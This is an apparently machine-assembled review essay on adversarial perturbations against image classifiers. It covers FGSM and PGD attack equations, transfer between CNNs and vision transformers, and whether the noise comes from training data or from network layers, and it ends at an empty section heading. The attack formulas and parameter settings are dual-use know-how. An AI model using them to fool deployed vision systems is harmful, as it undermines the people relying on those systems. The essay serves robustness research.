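# Why pixel-space adversarial perturbations transfer poorly across architectures and break under resizing and cropping

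## Adversarial perturbations, transfer and image preprocessing

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. When the model classifies images, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described such changes for deep networks and reported that many of the altered images also misled other networks, including some with a different number of layers and some trained on entirely separate data. Researchers call this effect transfer. An attacker can use it against a model whose inner workings are secret by computing a perturbation on another model and trying it on the secret one.

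How well an adversarial perturbation transfers between models varies widely. Perturbations computed pixel by pixel often look like fine-grained texture, and many researchers link that appearance to two weaknesses: the perturbations lose effect when the image is resized or cropped, and they work less well on models with a different architecture. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) states this view and proposes an attack meant to avoid both weaknesses. Whether the view is right depends partly on what an attack computes and partly on how an image is processed before it reaches the classifier.

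### How an attack computes a perturbation

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three values each, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A classifier turns those numbers into a score for every possible label. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. An attack leaves the parameters alone and changes the pixels so that the loss goes up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a maximisation under a constraint. For a limit on each colour value it reads:

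$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\epsilon$ the budget. The l-infinity norm of $\delta$ is its largest absolute entry, so the constraint allows every colour value in the image to change by up to $\epsilon$. A pixel-space attack changes the pixel values directly, under a limit of this kind.

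The simplest one takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each colour value, and the sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative. With a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, a red value of 120 with a gradient of −0.003 drops to 104. A neighbouring value of 200 with a gradient of +0.00002 also moves by the full 16, to 216, although the loss hardly depends on it. A value of 250 with a positive gradient would reach 266, so the attack clips it to 255.

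Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such tiny changes are enough because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose part of a network multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average size $m$ and adds the results. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with an average weight size of 0.01, a change of 1/255 per value shifts the sum by about 5.9. Random noise of the same size raises the sum at some inputs and lowers it at others, so its effects cancel out on average. In their best-known example, a change about as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit image made GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, label a panda a gibbon.

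Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step many times and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is normally much smaller than the budget, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the permitted range back to its edge. In the review and benchmark of transfer attacks *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) follow what they call common practice, with a budget of 16/255, a step of 1.6/255 and ten steps. On the 0-to-255 scale, a colour value that began at 120 may then range from 104 to 136. If the attack has brought it to 135.2 and the gradient is still positive, the next step gives 136.8, and the projection returns it to 136.

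Iterative FGSM is closely related to PGD, and papers sometimes use the two names interchangeably. As *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains, iterative FGSM starts from the clean image and sets the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, so the perturbation cannot exceed the budget. PGD starts from a random point near the image and allows any step size, so it needs the projection to stay within the budget.

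More steps make the attack stronger on the model that supplies the gradients, but not necessarily on other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) found in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that iterative FGSM almost always succeeded on the source model, but transferred worse than the one-step version in most of their comparisons. They compared this to overfitting. To improve transfer, they added momentum, so that each step follows a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. Many later transfer attacks build on this method.

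All of these attacks are untargeted in the form given here, meaning that any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer $t$, chosen in advance. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents both versions of FGSM. The targeted version replaces the correct label with $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for $t$. Targeted attacks are much harder in practice, and Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for them instead of ten.

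The same maximisation can also be used for defence. In adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues use it to perturb the training images, then adjust the model's parameters to minimise the loss on those images. A model trained this way is called robust, though only against the kind and size of perturbation used in training.

### Surrogates, target models and success rates

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation using gradients from one model, the surrogate, and then tries it on another, the target model. Many papers call the target model the victim, and the term is unrelated to the target label of a targeted attack. When the surrogate and target are the same model, the attack is white-box, and its success indicates how strong the optimisation was but not whether the perturbation transfers.

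The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of images that the model misclassifies after the perturbation, but definitions differ in which images count. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 images that all their models had classified correctly, so every error was new. Wang and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of adversarial images, a formula that does not exclude images the target model already got wrong. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, gave a formal definition that counts the images on which the target model's answer changes, regardless of the true label.

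The gap between these can be large. If a target model misclassifies 20 of 100 clean images, a perturbation that does nothing scores 20 per cent when all 100 images count, but zero when only the 80 correctly classified ones count. Shaar and colleagues report an average success rate of 10.2 per cent for real images that had only been passed through an image encoder and decoder, with no attack. A transfer rate of 12 per cent in a table like theirs would therefore mean the attack had almost no effect.

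### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles over a given distance. In an image 224 pixels wide, one-pixel columns that alternate between light and dark make 112 cycles, which is the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent, known as the Nyquist frequency. A pattern that brightens and fades gradually only twice across the image has a very low frequency. Fur, gravel and sensor noise contain a lot of high-frequency detail, while skies and shadows are mostly low-frequency.

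The Fourier transform rewrites an image or perturbation as a sum of wave patterns like these, each with a frequency, direction and strength. The power spectrum gives the squared strength of each pattern. To plot one for a perturbation, Shaar and colleagues subtract the clean image from the attacked one, transform each colour channel, and average the power over rings of equal frequency, from 0 (uniform brightness) to 1 (Nyquist). A smooth perturbation produces a curve that starts high and drops steeply, while fine texture keeps the curve higher at high frequencies. The averaging can be slightly misleading because outer rings contain more wave patterns than inner ones. When the curve is perfectly flat, about three quarters of the energy up to Nyquist lies above half the Nyquist frequency.

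*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) plotted average spectra over 5,000 test images for each kind of corruption and found that the changes made by noise and blur had relatively more high-frequency content than those made by fog, frost, brightness or contrast.

A spectrum shows how a perturbation's energy is distributed across frequencies, but not which part of that energy causes the error. A small low-frequency component might cause most of it. Researchers therefore test the model directly with a Fourier heat map, which *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) applied to ImageNet classifiers among others. As *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes, they add a single wave pattern of fixed strength to the test images, record the error rate, and repeat this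 for every frequency. A high error rate at a given frequency means the model is sensitive to it. However, a single wave added to every image is much cruder than a perturbation fitted to one image.

### From image file to network

A convolutional network, or CNN, slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image, and each filter responds to a local pattern wherever it occurs. Later layers combine those responses over increasingly large areas, usually on coarser grids. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into patches and relates them through attention, which lets each patch's representation draw on every other patch from the first layer on. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 image becomes 196 patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a plain transformer on such patches could match the best CNNs after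 training on large amounts of data.

Both kinds of network normally receive a preprocessed version of the image. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, a common pipeline resizes the picture so that its shorter side is 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224-by-224 square. It then normalises the colour values by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. Resizing computes new pixel values from the old ones, a process called resampling. When an image shrinks without enough smoothing beforehand, fine detail can reappear as a false, coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing. Cropping a 256-pixel square to 224 pixels discards about 23 per cent of its area.

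An attacker can add the perturbation before or after preprocessing. If the attacker perturbs the finished 224-by-224 image, the perturbation is never resampled, so the experiment doesn't test whether it survives resizing. If the attacker changes the original file, the perturbation goes through the same preprocessing as the photograph. Wang and colleagues resize all their 299-by-299 images to 224 by 224, so an attack computed on the resized images doesn't have to survive that step. Shaar and colleagues' method produces 256-by-256 images, whereas standard classifiers take 224 by 224. They deal with this mismatch by expectation over transformations, which means optimising the perturbation for its average effect over many random resizings and crops.

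The meaning of the budget also depends on whether the perturbation is added before or after normalisation. A limit of 16/255 applies to colour values before normalisation. Dividing by a typical ImageNet standard deviation of about 0.225 changes the same limit from 0.063 to 0.28, so it is hard to judge an attack's strength from $\epsilon$ without knowing its scale.

### The claim

Shaar and colleagues write in their abstract that optimising in pixel space often produces "high-frequency, texture-like noise that is brittle to common preprocessing", such as resizing and cropping, and that this noise "transfers poorly across architectures". In the introduction they drop the "often" and add a cause, which is that pixel-space gradients "naturally exploit high-frequency, non-robust features that are architecture-specific". A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps predict the label in the data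 but that a small perturbation can reverse.

The claim that pixel-space perturbations are texture-like, break under preprocessing and transfer poorly across architectures combines three claims, each of which could hold without the others. For example, a perturbation might be full of fine texture and still transfer well, or transfer badly for reasons unrelated to frequency. Testing whether perturbations are texture-like requires measuring their spectrum. Testing fragility requires measuring the effect of the same perturbation on the same model before and after preprocessing. Testing transfer requires comparing pairs of models, preferably in a way that separates the effect of architecture from that of training.

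The citations support these claims unevenly. Shaar and colleagues cite 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues and by Tsipras and colleagues for the role of high-frequency, non-robust features. Yet the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites Ilyas and colleagues to explain why perturbations transfer regardless of architecture, which is nearly the opposite of "architecture-specific". For fragility under resizing and cropping, the introduction cites Engstrom and colleagues, who fooled CNNs with rotations and translations, and Xie and colleagues, who proposed input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step of an attack.

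The claim that perturbations transfer poorly from CNNs to ViTs has the weakest support. Shaar and colleagues cite two papers for it, by Papernot and colleagues (2016) and Dong and colleagues (online in 2017, at a conference in 2018). Both predate the ViT, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in October 2020. Dong and colleagues tested seven networks from the Inception and ResNet families, all of them CNNs. Papernot and colleagues used 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and compared a small CNN with older methods such as decision trees and logistic regression. They even open their abstract by noting that adversarial examples often affect models with different architectures. Dong and colleagues do support the weaker claim that most attacks at the time had low success on models the attacker could not inspect. The claim about ViTs may still be true, but it needs other evidence,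 such as the benchmark by Wang and colleagues and the experiments in *Latent Transfer Attack* itself, both of which include transformer targets.

There are three competing explanations for this pattern. The first is that training photographs contain fine, non-robust detail that helps predict the label, models learn to use it, and attacks exploit what the models have learned. The second is that the network layers the gradient passes through, together with many small optimiser steps fitted to a single surrogate, leave a texture in the perturbation that other models do not respond to. The third is that adversarial noise has no fixed frequency, and its frequency depends on the data and the training method. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarises earlier experiments consistent with this third explanation, in which ordinarily trained CNNs were sensitive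 to all but low frequencies and adversarially trained ones were sensitive to low-frequency noise.

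## The view that the noise exploits fine detail in the training data

Training adjusts a classifier to predict labels, whether or not people can see the patterns it uses, so the classifier may come to depend on faint texture in the photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for this view. Its main evidence is that networks learned to recognise ordinary photographs after training on images whose labels matched only the adversarial perturbations.

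### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. Take two classes, labelled $y=-1$ and $y=+1$. A feature is useful to degree $\rho$, for some $\rho$ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$$

In words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful to degree $\gamma$, again above zero, if the correlation holds up when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for every image:

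$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can push its average correlation with the label below zero using perturbations from the set $\Delta$. This set contains the perturbations within the budget, so the same feature can be robust at 2/255 and non-robust at 16/255. These definitions don't involve frequency, so a faint tint over the whole image could be a non-robust feature, just as fine texture could.

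*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that, under these definitions, adding a fragile, useless signal to a robust, useful one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although an attacker can reverse only the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues concede this and rely on their experiment to rule out such cases.

### Training on perturbed images with the wrong labels

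Ilyas and colleagues started with a ResNet-50, a common CNN, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a target class, ran 100 steps of targeted PGD towards it and relabelled the image as that class. For example, a dog image with a faint perturbation towards "cat" was labelled "cat", though anyone looking at it would see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

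The experiment used two versions of the training set. With random targets, the visible object gives no clue to the image's new label. With shifted targets, each image gets the label of the class after its own in the list, so the visible object consistently indicates the wrong class. The table gives accuracy on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet sorts some of ImageNet's animals into nine groups.

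| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The l2 norm of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squared changes) was limited to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, with colour values between 0 and 1. Either limit, spread evenly over the image (224 by 224 pixels for Restricted ImageNet), allows a change of about 2/255 per colour value.

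If the original network had relied only on Goh's mixtures, the attack would have flipped their useless half, and the new network would have learned nothing of value for clean images. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that when targets are random, the perturbations can carry weak traces of robust features, which could explain at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88 per cent. Shifted targets rule out this explanation, because the robust features then point strongly to the wrong class and a small perturbation cannot reverse them.

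Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether the new CIFAR-10 network relied more on the hidden pattern or the visible object. On clean images, the network trained with shifted targets gave the true label 43.7 per cent of the time and the shifted label 16.2 per cent, so it relied more on the hidden pattern. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the figures were 5.8 and 65.5 per cent.

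To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-target images made with the ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on clean test images, the more often perturbations from the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. Shared non-robust features would produce that pattern, but five architectures are few, and one that resembles a ResNet-50 in other ways might also score high on both measures. None of the five could have been a ViT, which did not exist in 2019. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, make a similar complaint about older theories of transfer and list this one as tested only on CNNs. They also object to very large perturbation budgets. That objection seems less fair here, because a change of 4/255, the budget they recommend, at every colour value of a 224-by-224 image has an l2 norm of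 about 6, twice the limit that Ilyas and colleagues used.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the relabelling result on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, getting 62.0 per cent with random targets and 33.4 per cent with shifted ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical images, and uses adversarial training at 4/255 to measure how performance changes as a model relies less on such features.

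A companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues now looks weaker. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 48 per cent accuracy under attack at an l2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4 per cent after training on the originals. Crawford and colleagues tested a network trained this way against l-infinity attacks. It kept 42.2 per cent accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0 per cent at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6 per cent. Changing the data therefore removes some of the vulnerability, but much less than adversarial training does.

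### From hidden patterns to fine detail

Support for the idea that the hidden patterns are fine-grained came from other work of the same period. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) used the Fourier transform to split images into low frequencies, inside a chosen radius, and high frequencies, outside it. It argued that CNNs exploit the high-frequency part, which people hardly perceive, and that this is one reason a network's behaviour can seem strange even when it generalises well. In a comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer demonstrated models that learn from high-frequency components alone. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied to this and other comments in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), where they welcomed the result as another case of models learning from data that looks meaningless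 to people.

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely on texture or shape by showing them pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Given a cat with elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 assigned 63.9 per cent confidence to "Indian elephant", and its top three guesses did not include a cat. The same architecture relied on shape instead when trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in altered visual styles, so the preference for texture must have depended on the training images.

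That fits the data view, but elephant skin is very different from adversarial noise. People can see the wrinkles, and a perturbation of 2/255 could hardly reproduce them. Texture bias is evidence that CNNs use local surface patterns, but the relabelling experiment is better evidence of whether they also use patterns too faint to see.

### A worked example with two frequency bands

An attack may put nearly all its energy into fine detail even if fine detail is no more informative than broad shading. A simplified version of the Gaussian model that Ilyas and colleagues analysed shows why. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, the strengths of a low-frequency band and a high-frequency band. Both are normally distributed within each of two equally common classes.

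| | Low band | High band |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class means | 10 | 0.5 |
| Variance within a class | 100 | 0.25 |
| Squared difference ÷ variance | 1 | 1 |
| Optimal weight (difference ÷ variance) | 0.1 | 2 |

The bands separate the classes equally well. A classifier that used only one band would be right about 69 per cent of the time, and one that used both would be right about 76 per cent of the time. The best linear rule is a weighted sum of the two bands. Its gradient is the set of weights, so an attack that follows the gradient changes the high band 20 times as much as the low band. Energy grows with the square of the change, so the high band receives 400 times as much energy.

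The formal definitions lead to the same result. After scaling, each band has a usefulness of about 0.45. If an attacker may shift a band by 0.5, the low band's usefulness drops only to 0.40, while the high band's falls to −0.45, so only the low band is robust to a shift of that size.

The factor of 400 assumes that the two bands vary independently within each class, that the classifier is linear and has learned the ideal weights, and that a unit of change uses the same amount of the attacker's budget in either band, as it does under an l2 budget. FGSM and the usual form of PGD keep only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so they would not reproduce the ratio exactly. The example also assumes that the high band helps to tell the classes apart. If its class means differed by 0.025 instead of 0.5, its weight would be 0.1, the same as the low band's, and the attack would split its energy evenly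 between them.

Adversarial training would shift the balance. In the Gaussian model, Ilyas and colleagues found that it leaves the learned means alone and replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ with

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ gets smaller as the training budget grows. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 for illustration gives variances of about 102 and 1.64, and the ratio of energies falls from 400 to about 10. The classifier has become less sensitive to the fine detail, even though that detail is as informative as before.

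### What the view predicts

If two models have learned the same fine detail, a perturbation that reverses it should fool both, whatever their architecture. To predict the poor transfer across architectures that Shaar and colleagues describe, the view therefore needs the further premise that CNNs and transformers learn different details from the same photographs. Engstrom and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of the features behind adversarial examples. Even CNNs vary somewhat. In *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly the loss of several ImageNet models responds to each frequency component, and found clearly different patterns for Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and ResNet-152.

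In the two-band example, a step along the gradient with an l2 budget of 1 changes the classifier's score by 2.0, the whole gap between the class averages. If smoothing then removes the high band, the same perturbation changes the score by only 0.005, while accuracy on clean images falls from 76 to 69 per cent. Preprocessing that removes the fine detail should therefore make the attack ineffective with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

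Preprocessing that leaves the detail in place should have much less effect. A network trained on randomly cropped images has to learn features that survive cropping, so a perturbation made from those features should survive it too. Crawford and colleagues tested this on a network trained with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. They attacked it with 100 steps of targeted PGD at 16/255, without accounting for these transformations, and then applied the transformations to the finished images. The network still gave the target label 95.1 per cent of the time. They did not test resizing, the perturbation budget was large, and the images were small, so the result may not carry over to an ImageNet pipeline. Still, it is evidence that exploiting non-robust features and breaking under cropping are different properties.

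### Perturbations that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build perturbations that owe nothing to useful features. He attacked one ResNet-18, $f$, trained on CIFAR-10, and used ten others, $f_i$, trained from different random starting weights, to steer the attack. It minimises

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{targ}}) + \mathbb{E}_i[L(f_i, x, y)]$$

The loss on $f$ pulls that network towards the target class, while the average loss on the other ten holds them to the correct class. A pattern that all the networks had learned would mislead the ten as well, so the attack has to find a weakness peculiar to $f$. Nakkiran then tried the perturbations on a freshly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted targets. These are his results for ten steps at 8/255:

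| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the target label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| New network gives the target label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After relabelled training: true labels on clean images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After relabelled training: shifted labels on clean images | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His perturbations fool the attacked network almost every time, but they barely transfer, and a new network trained on the perturbed images learns nothing useful about clean ones. He also built a toy dataset of all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can separate these images robustly, but when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted even the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. Overfitting produced this weakness even though the data contained no fragile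 detail.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the "bugs" in models would still leave the ones that do. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations strengthen the link between features and transfer, because the perturbations that fail to transfer are also ones from which models fail to learn useful features, and they fall on the trend line from the five architectures. This is a good answer as far as transfer is concerned.

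Their further claim that networks rely more on the hidden pattern than on the visible object has weaker support, because the result seems to depend on the attack. The claim holds for their own CIFAR-10 network, but in Nakkiran's run with ordinary PGD at 8/255, the new network matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones. Under an l2 budget of 2.5, the network matched the true labels more often, at 33.2 per cent against 27.3 per cent for the shifted ones.

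It was still unclear how often ordinary attacks produce each kind of perturbation. To measure this, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks identical to the attacked one except for their starting weights, and recorded how far each successful attack changed the four networks' combined output. A score of 1 means a change as large as the typical difference between clean images of the two classes, and a score near 0 means the attack had almost no effect on the four networks. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the share of adversarial images scoring below 0.1 was 64.3 per cent at a perturbation budget of 1/255, 39.6 per cent at 3/255, 14.5 per cent at 5/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. If ImageNet models behave similarly, almost all perturbations at the usual transfer budget of 16/255 change shared features.

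The score is a measure of transfer, so using it alone as evidence that features cause transfer would be circular. As an independent check, Crawford and colleagues used Nakkiran's method to make non-transferring perturbations, and found that training on them gave only 11.3 per cent accuracy with random targets and 7.8 per cent with shifted ones. Under the same flips, crops, rotations and colour changes as before, 85.7 per cent of these images went back to their correct label. In this test, perturbations that exploited quirks of a single network were brittle, while those that exploited the data remained effective. All the networks in each comparison shared an architecture, so the score cannot show whether a transformer would respond to the same features.

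### How far the detail belongs to the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are really useful. They built image sets that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features of a network trained with labels. They then trained new models on these sets in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. They measured each model's accuracy with a linear classifier on top, and divided it by the accuracy of a model trained the same way on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The non-robust features worked well only for training with labels, so Li and colleagues call them shortcuts.

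The relabelling result still holds, because the shortcuts predict the labels of real photographs, but this finding narrows the sense in which they are "in the data". Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the models trained without labels, and those transferred poorly too, so the low scores do not seem to arise only because the original features came from a network trained with labels.

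Transfer followed the same division. Perturbations transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3 that were all trained on labels, but poorly between two ResNet-50s when one was trained on labels and the other by contrastive learning. This is evidence against architecture as the cause of poor transfer, although all three label-trained models were CNNs.

Other findings are hard to trace to the details of any particular dataset. In *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) developed an attack for images whose classes and resolution the attacker does not know in advance. It added much the same texture-like noise to every image, consisting mainly of one sine wave per colour channel. Optimising only those three waves worked about as well. The waves do not resemble objects in the training images, such as dogs or aeroplanes. They may work by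 obscuring the detail that a network relies on, which could be consistent with the data view, or by exploiting something that the networks share regardless of their training images.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose an explanation based on superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, which forces the features to overlap slightly. An attacker can activate many unrelated features a little, and their overlaps add up to a large change in the target feature. Gorton and Lewis argue that this would make the perturbation look like noise, because the activated features are otherwise unrelated. Superposition could also explain the relabelling result, since the perturbations would still contain combinations of useful features.

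Their evidence comes mostly from toy models that squeeze 100 features into 20 units. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. They could not vary superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they used an indirect measure, which suggested that adversarially trained versions had less of it. They did not test whether superposition determines the frequency of the noise or how well it transfers.

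## The view that the noise comes from the network and the optimiser

The fine texture in adversarial noise could come from the network and the optimiser as well as from the training photographs. An attack computes its gradient through the layers of one particular network, then uses a particular rule to turn that gradient into pixel changes. Both steps can add texture, so the noise might look much the same even if fine detail in photographs were useless for recognising objects.

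### How strided layers mark the gradient

An attack computes the gradient at the pixels by working backwards through the network from the loss. At a convolutional layer, the gradient at each input is a sum over the outputs it helped to compute, with each output's gradient multiplied by the connecting weight. An input that feeds more outputs therefore tends to have a larger gradient.

Consider a one-dimensional convolution with a filter three pixels wide, weights all equal to 1, and a stride of 2, meaning that the filter moves two pixels between outputs. Pixels 0, 1 and 2 feed the first output, pixels 2, 3 and 4 the second, and pixels 4, 5 and 6 the third. Away from the edges, even-numbered pixels feed two outputs and odd-numbered pixels feed one. If every output has a gradient of 1, the pixels receive

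$$2,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ \dots$$

This pattern alternates between 0.5 above and 0.5 below an average of 1.5. It repeats every two pixels, which is the Nyquist frequency, and comes entirely from the filter's width and stride, regardless of the image.

In two dimensions, a 3-by-3 filter with equal weights and a stride of 2 gives gradients of 4, 2 and 1 in a regular grid. A filter four pixels wide would cover every pixel twice along each axis, and the alternation would vanish. The first layer of a ResNet-50 has filters seven pixels wide with a stride of 2, which gives a weaker alternation of 4, 3, 4, 3 along each axis. Learned weights are rarely equal, but even and odd pixels are still multiplied by different weights, so some alternation usually remains. Later strided layers work on coarser grids, where neighbouring positions are two, four or more pixels apart, so their patterns have lower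 frequencies.

Pooling layers, which summarise small blocks of values, also create patterns in the gradient. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each block and sends the whole gradient back to it. If a row contains 5, 3, 2, 7 and the blocks are two wide, a gradient of 1 at each output becomes 1, 0, 0, 1 at the input. Average pooling divides the gradient equally within each block, so it is constant inside a block but can change abruptly at the boundary.

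A ViT has a coarser grid. Its first layer applies the same weights to every patch, so it is a convolution whose stride equals its kernel width. No pixel belongs to two patches, which removes the uneven coverage, but the gradient can still jump at patch boundaries. If every 16-pixel patch received the same gradient from the later layers, the input gradient would repeat every 16 pixels. In an image 224 pixels wide, such a pattern contains only frequencies that are multiples of 14 cycles per image width.

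Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found similar patterns in *Feature Visualization* when they optimised images from random noise to activate chosen parts of GoogLeNet. The results were mostly noise, full of high-frequency patterns to which the network responded strongly. They thought strided convolutions and pooling were an important part of the cause, because each adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient's magnitude, but they said they didn't fully understand the effect. Their images had no perturbation budget and did not start from a photograph, so the link to adversarial perturbations is a close analogy rather than direct evidence.

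### Small filters and fine detail

Layers also affect which features a network learns. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue that small filters push CNNs towards fine detail. They start from the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a filter confined to a few pixels must spread over a wide range of frequencies. A filter one pixel wide responds equally to all frequencies. A filter with three equal weights responds to the finest possible pattern (+1, −1, +1) a third as strongly as it does to uniform brightness, while one with 31 equal weights responds only a thirty-first as strongly.

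To test the idea, they added a faint signal for each class to the CIFAR-10 training and test images and checked which architectures learned to use it. The signal occupied low, medium or high frequencies. These are the test accuracies for linear networks with three hidden layers. Without the signal, linear networks of these types scored between 35 and 41 per cent.

| Type of layer | Low | Medium | High |
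|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, same weights everywhere (ordinary convolution) | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small filters, different weights at each position | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Filters as wide as the image | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

All four types of network were given the same high-frequency signal, but only ordinary convolution made full use of it. Doing so required both small filters and reusing the same weights across the image. Depth also mattered, since ordinary convolution with one hidden layer reached only 53.6 per cent on that signal. The signal's strength differed between bands, so the columns can't be compared, but differences within a column are hard to attribute to anything except architecture.

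The adversarial perturbations followed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from networks with small shared filters had more high-frequency energy than those from the other types. On MNIST, whose handwritten digits have little useful fine detail, the difference disappeared. This lends substantial support to the data view, since the layers seem to amplify reliance on fine detail only when the data contains useful fine detail.

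Ortega Caro and colleagues later included ViTs with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels. PGD perturbations for all of these had more low-frequency energy than those for a ResNet-18 whose training they had stopped at a similar accuracy, about 80 per cent. Smaller patches gave higher frequencies, and giving each patch its own weights in the first layer lowered the frequencies further. This last comparison is the most informative because it changes only the first layer. White-box PGD still succeeded on at least 99.7 per cent of images for every ViT, but these rates are too close to 100 per cent to tell whether some models needed larger perturbations than others.

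### Aliasing between layers

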